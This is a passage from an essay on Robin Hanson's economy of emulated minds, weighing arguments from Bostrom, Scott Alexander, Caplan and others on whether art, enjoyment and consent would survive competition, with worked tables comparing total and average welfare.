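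Play and art might survive as display. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so it gives peahens reliable information about his health. Human wit, dancing and expensive clothes may have a similar function, and future minds will also need to convince each other of their abilities. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough:

- **Reproduction without mates.** Many of nature's displays attract a sexual partner, but an upload that copies itself has no need of one.
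- **Cheaper proof.** Lenders already trust bank statements more than designer suits. An auditor able to inspect a mind directly could certify its abilities, which would make an impressive performance unnecessary.
- **Worthless display.** Some costly signals have no value in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying great quantities of their own wealth.

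Auditing is the most damaging of the three, because it would replace displays made to allies and employers as well as to mates. But it works only where an auditor knows what to look for. Creativity, unlike a bank balance, may be hard to certify without asking someone to create something. Display might therefore protect some of the arts in some trades, but this is far less than most people would want to keep.

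### Alexander and minds that can be edited

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, named the wider pattern after Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. In what he calls a multipolar trap, each competitor can get ahead by giving up something they all value. Those who do so displace the rest, and once everyone has given it up, nobody is ahead. He imagines island rats that make art while food is plentiful. When the island fills up, the rats that abandon art to look for food survive, and the artists die out.

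He also gives four reasons why this has not already happened to us. Surplus wealth lets people behave inefficiently. Employers can demand only so much, because a human worker who never sleeps soon becomes useless. Firms have to please customers, and governments and other institutions restrain competition. A Malthusian economy of digital minds would weaken the first two protections, since there would be no surplus and engineers could alter the workers. It might also weaken the third, if most customers were digital minds with nothing to spend on pleasure.

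Alexander had put the point to Hanson directly. In Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he argues that severe competition, combined with the ability to edit one's own mind and other people's, must remove everything that does not contribute directly to output, including love, family, art and hobbies. He thinks Bostrom is even gloomier, because Bostrom fears that consciousness would disappear too, leaving what *Superintelligence* calls "A Disneyland with no children". Alexander's one hope is that such an economy would become so automatic that it resembled a new kind of physics, in which patterns might start to replicate and eventually evolve minds. He says that half of the essay should have been a science-fiction story.

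Alexander's word "must" is too strong. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that he seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that the outlook improves if people are only 95% selfish. Some kindness does help agents trust each other and keep agreements, but unless it brings them allies or better partners, they will fall steadily behind rivals who reinvest everything.

Hanson answers that minds will be hard to edit. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the journalist John Horgan, he says that ems inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, so they keep most of those desires, even ones that no longer serve a purpose. When a reader of Econlib suggested removing self-awareness and keeping the intellect, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a separate part of the brain to cut out. The reader agreed, but doubted that anyone could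 emulate whole brains without learning far more about how each part works. Engineers would also have many copies to experiment on.

This makes Hanson's case more convincing for the first ems than for their successors. He expects the early em era to last only a year or two by outside clocks, but its fast inhabitants would experience it as millennia, which is plenty of time to learn how to alter their own minds. His argument also depends on ems being copies of human brains. He told Horgan that when people write programs directly, they can specify what the programs want. Today's AI systems fall between these two cases, because developers train them rather than specify their desires directly, and the results can be as tangled as the products of evolution.

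### Whether enjoyment helps or hinders work

Employers have a reason to keep a mind happy if happiness makes it work better, but competition will tend to remove happiness if it is a distraction. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom's book leaves open whether such minds would be happy. Competition would probably select people who like working, and ems would escape injury and other present sources of misery. But happiness evolved under conditions that may no longer apply.

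Participants in that discussion disagreed on the same point. Hanson said that ems could have surroundings we would consider luxurious. Someone objected that minds indifferent to their surroundings could give all their attention to the job and would replace those that cared. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not distract too much, but thought they could still be luxurious. Another participant suggested that people need something to be enthusiastic about more than they need comfort.

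Enthusiasm for work is much more likely to survive competition than leisure is. A mind that loves contract law costs no more to run than one that hates it, and it will accept a lower wage. Competition could therefore produce lawyers who are very contented but never listen to music. Whether such a life would be good or impoverished is partly a matter of values, and Bostrom would call it impoverished. But a mind with no feelings about contracts might draft them just as well. AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work, and researchers do not know whether any of them feels anything.

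In the same Econlib review, Caplan raises the possibility that employers would use pain and fear to make these minds work. Hanson had argued that employers rarely use pain on skilled workers today, which suggests that it does not motivate them well. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Where quitting meant death, as in Stalin's Soviet Union, the state used pain and terror freely, and he believes fear was a powerful motive even for its nuclear scientists. Hanson insists that having a low wage is not like being a slave, and historically he is right about most poor people, but a mind that someone else can copy, pause and restore cannot leave unless the law gives it a way to. Still, Caplan doubts that threats would be needed for long, because he expects employers to copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint.

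### Total and average welfare

Even if everyone agreed that subsistence minds would have lives barely worth living, they might still disagree about whether a future full of such lives would be good. For example, if a welfare of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, they might disagree about how a billion lives at a welfare of 100 compare with a trillion lives at a welfare of 1.

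| | A billion lives at 100 | A trillion lives at 1 | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Average welfare | 100 | 1 | about 1.1 |

The trillion poor lives have ten times the total welfare of the billion rich ones, but only a hundredth of the average welfare. The last column is closest to what Hanson predicts, since he expects vast numbers of ems alongside rich humans. Adding the poor lives harms none of the rich, but it lowers average welfare from 100 to about 1.1.

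Caplan writes that Hanson cares about aggregate welfare and so would deny that he is predicting doom. In *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson told one advocate of universal abundance that limiting population would mean the worst possible poverty for those who did not yet exist. This argument for total welfare treats people who never exist as if they were deprived. Someone who cares only about people who do or will exist would not count them as victims.

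The total rule implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion in 1984, and he found it very hard to accept.

Judging outcomes by average welfare has consequences that are just as hard to accept. If everyone in the world were in agony at −100, adding more people at −90 would raise the average and so count as an improvement. If the average covers everyone who has ever lived, the value of new lives also depends on how many people lived before and how well they lived. Suppose 100 billion past people had a welfare of 1. Adding a billion rich people at 100 would raise the average to about 2, while adding a trillion poor people at 1 would leave it at 1. Counting past people therefore shrinks the gap between the two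 futures from a hundredfold to about twofold.

A middle view counts only the welfare above some threshold, so a life must be clearly good before it adds value. In the comparison above, the billion rich lives come out ahead if the threshold is higher than about 0.9.

The total rule is also very sensitive to mistakes about what poor lives are like. If the trillion minds have a welfare of −1 instead of 1, the total for both groups drops from 1.1 trillion, the best in the table, to −0.9 trillion, far below the total for the billion rich lives alone. That is a difference of two points on a scale that runs to 100, and nobody can measure human welfare that precisely, let alone the welfare of an em.

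Even someone who accepts the total rule need not favour subsistence. Suppose 1,000 units of income are available each year, a life is neutral at an income of 1, and welfare is the natural logarithm of income, which fits the survey pattern of equal gains for each doubling. The possible populations include these:

| Income per person | People | Welfare per person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
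| 1.1 | 909 | 0.10 | 87 |
| 2.7 | 368 | 1.0 | 368 |
| 20 | 50 | 3.0 | 150 |

Total welfare is highest when income per person is about 2.7. If subsistence is at 1.1, fifty rich people are better than 909 poor ones even when judged by total welfare. But if comfort costs so little that a mind at subsistence already has a life as good as 2.7 would otherwise buy, it is best to let the population grow until everyone is at subsistence. Hanson's argument that more lives are better therefore depends on his argument that life at subsistence would be comfortable.

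A reader of Overcoming Bias went further, arguing that if total welfare is the goal, even a small chance of deliberately building enormous numbers of happy minds is worth more than whatever happiness competition leaves to poor descendants. Maximizing total welfare means comparing subsistence lives with the best use of the same resources, which unregulated competition would be unlikely to produce.

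### What a mind's consent would settle

Hanson's contract lawyer agreed to be copied, and her copy remembers agreeing. No human child agrees to be born, and the lawyer could predict her copy's feelings far better than parents can predict a child's. If she had good information and could have refused without hardship, her consent is some evidence that the copy's life is worth living.

Consent is much weaker evidence that a life is good when employers can choose whom to copy. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* argued that some people would agree to be copied with almost no guarantees, because they would not care what happened to their copies. In a low-wage world, others might permit drastic experiments on their minds in return for little more than a promise not to be left in agony, if the alternative was starvation. Alexander similarly argues that the ems that volunteer for short jobs will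 be the ones that don't mind being deleted. If one person in a thousand accepts the terms and employers copy only those people, every worker will have consented to a life that almost everyone else refused.

The copies could be asked later, when they know what the life is like. Hanson wrote that few people in the past had lives so terrible that they would rather have been dead. An objection in the same Overcoming Bias discussion is that this is the wrong test, and that people should instead be asked whether they would prefer never to have been born, knowing that their siblings would then have been better off. Someone may go on living out of fear of death, or because others depend on them, and still think it wrong to create another person with the same life.

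A copy's later consent would be more informative if the copy could stop working without penalty and still afford to exist, but very few could at subsistence. Even then, Bostrom and Shulman warn, consent means little if the mind's maker designed it to consent. Consent also would not prevent the outsourcing that Bostrom describes, because an upload could freely agree to every step, and there might be no one left to object by the last one.
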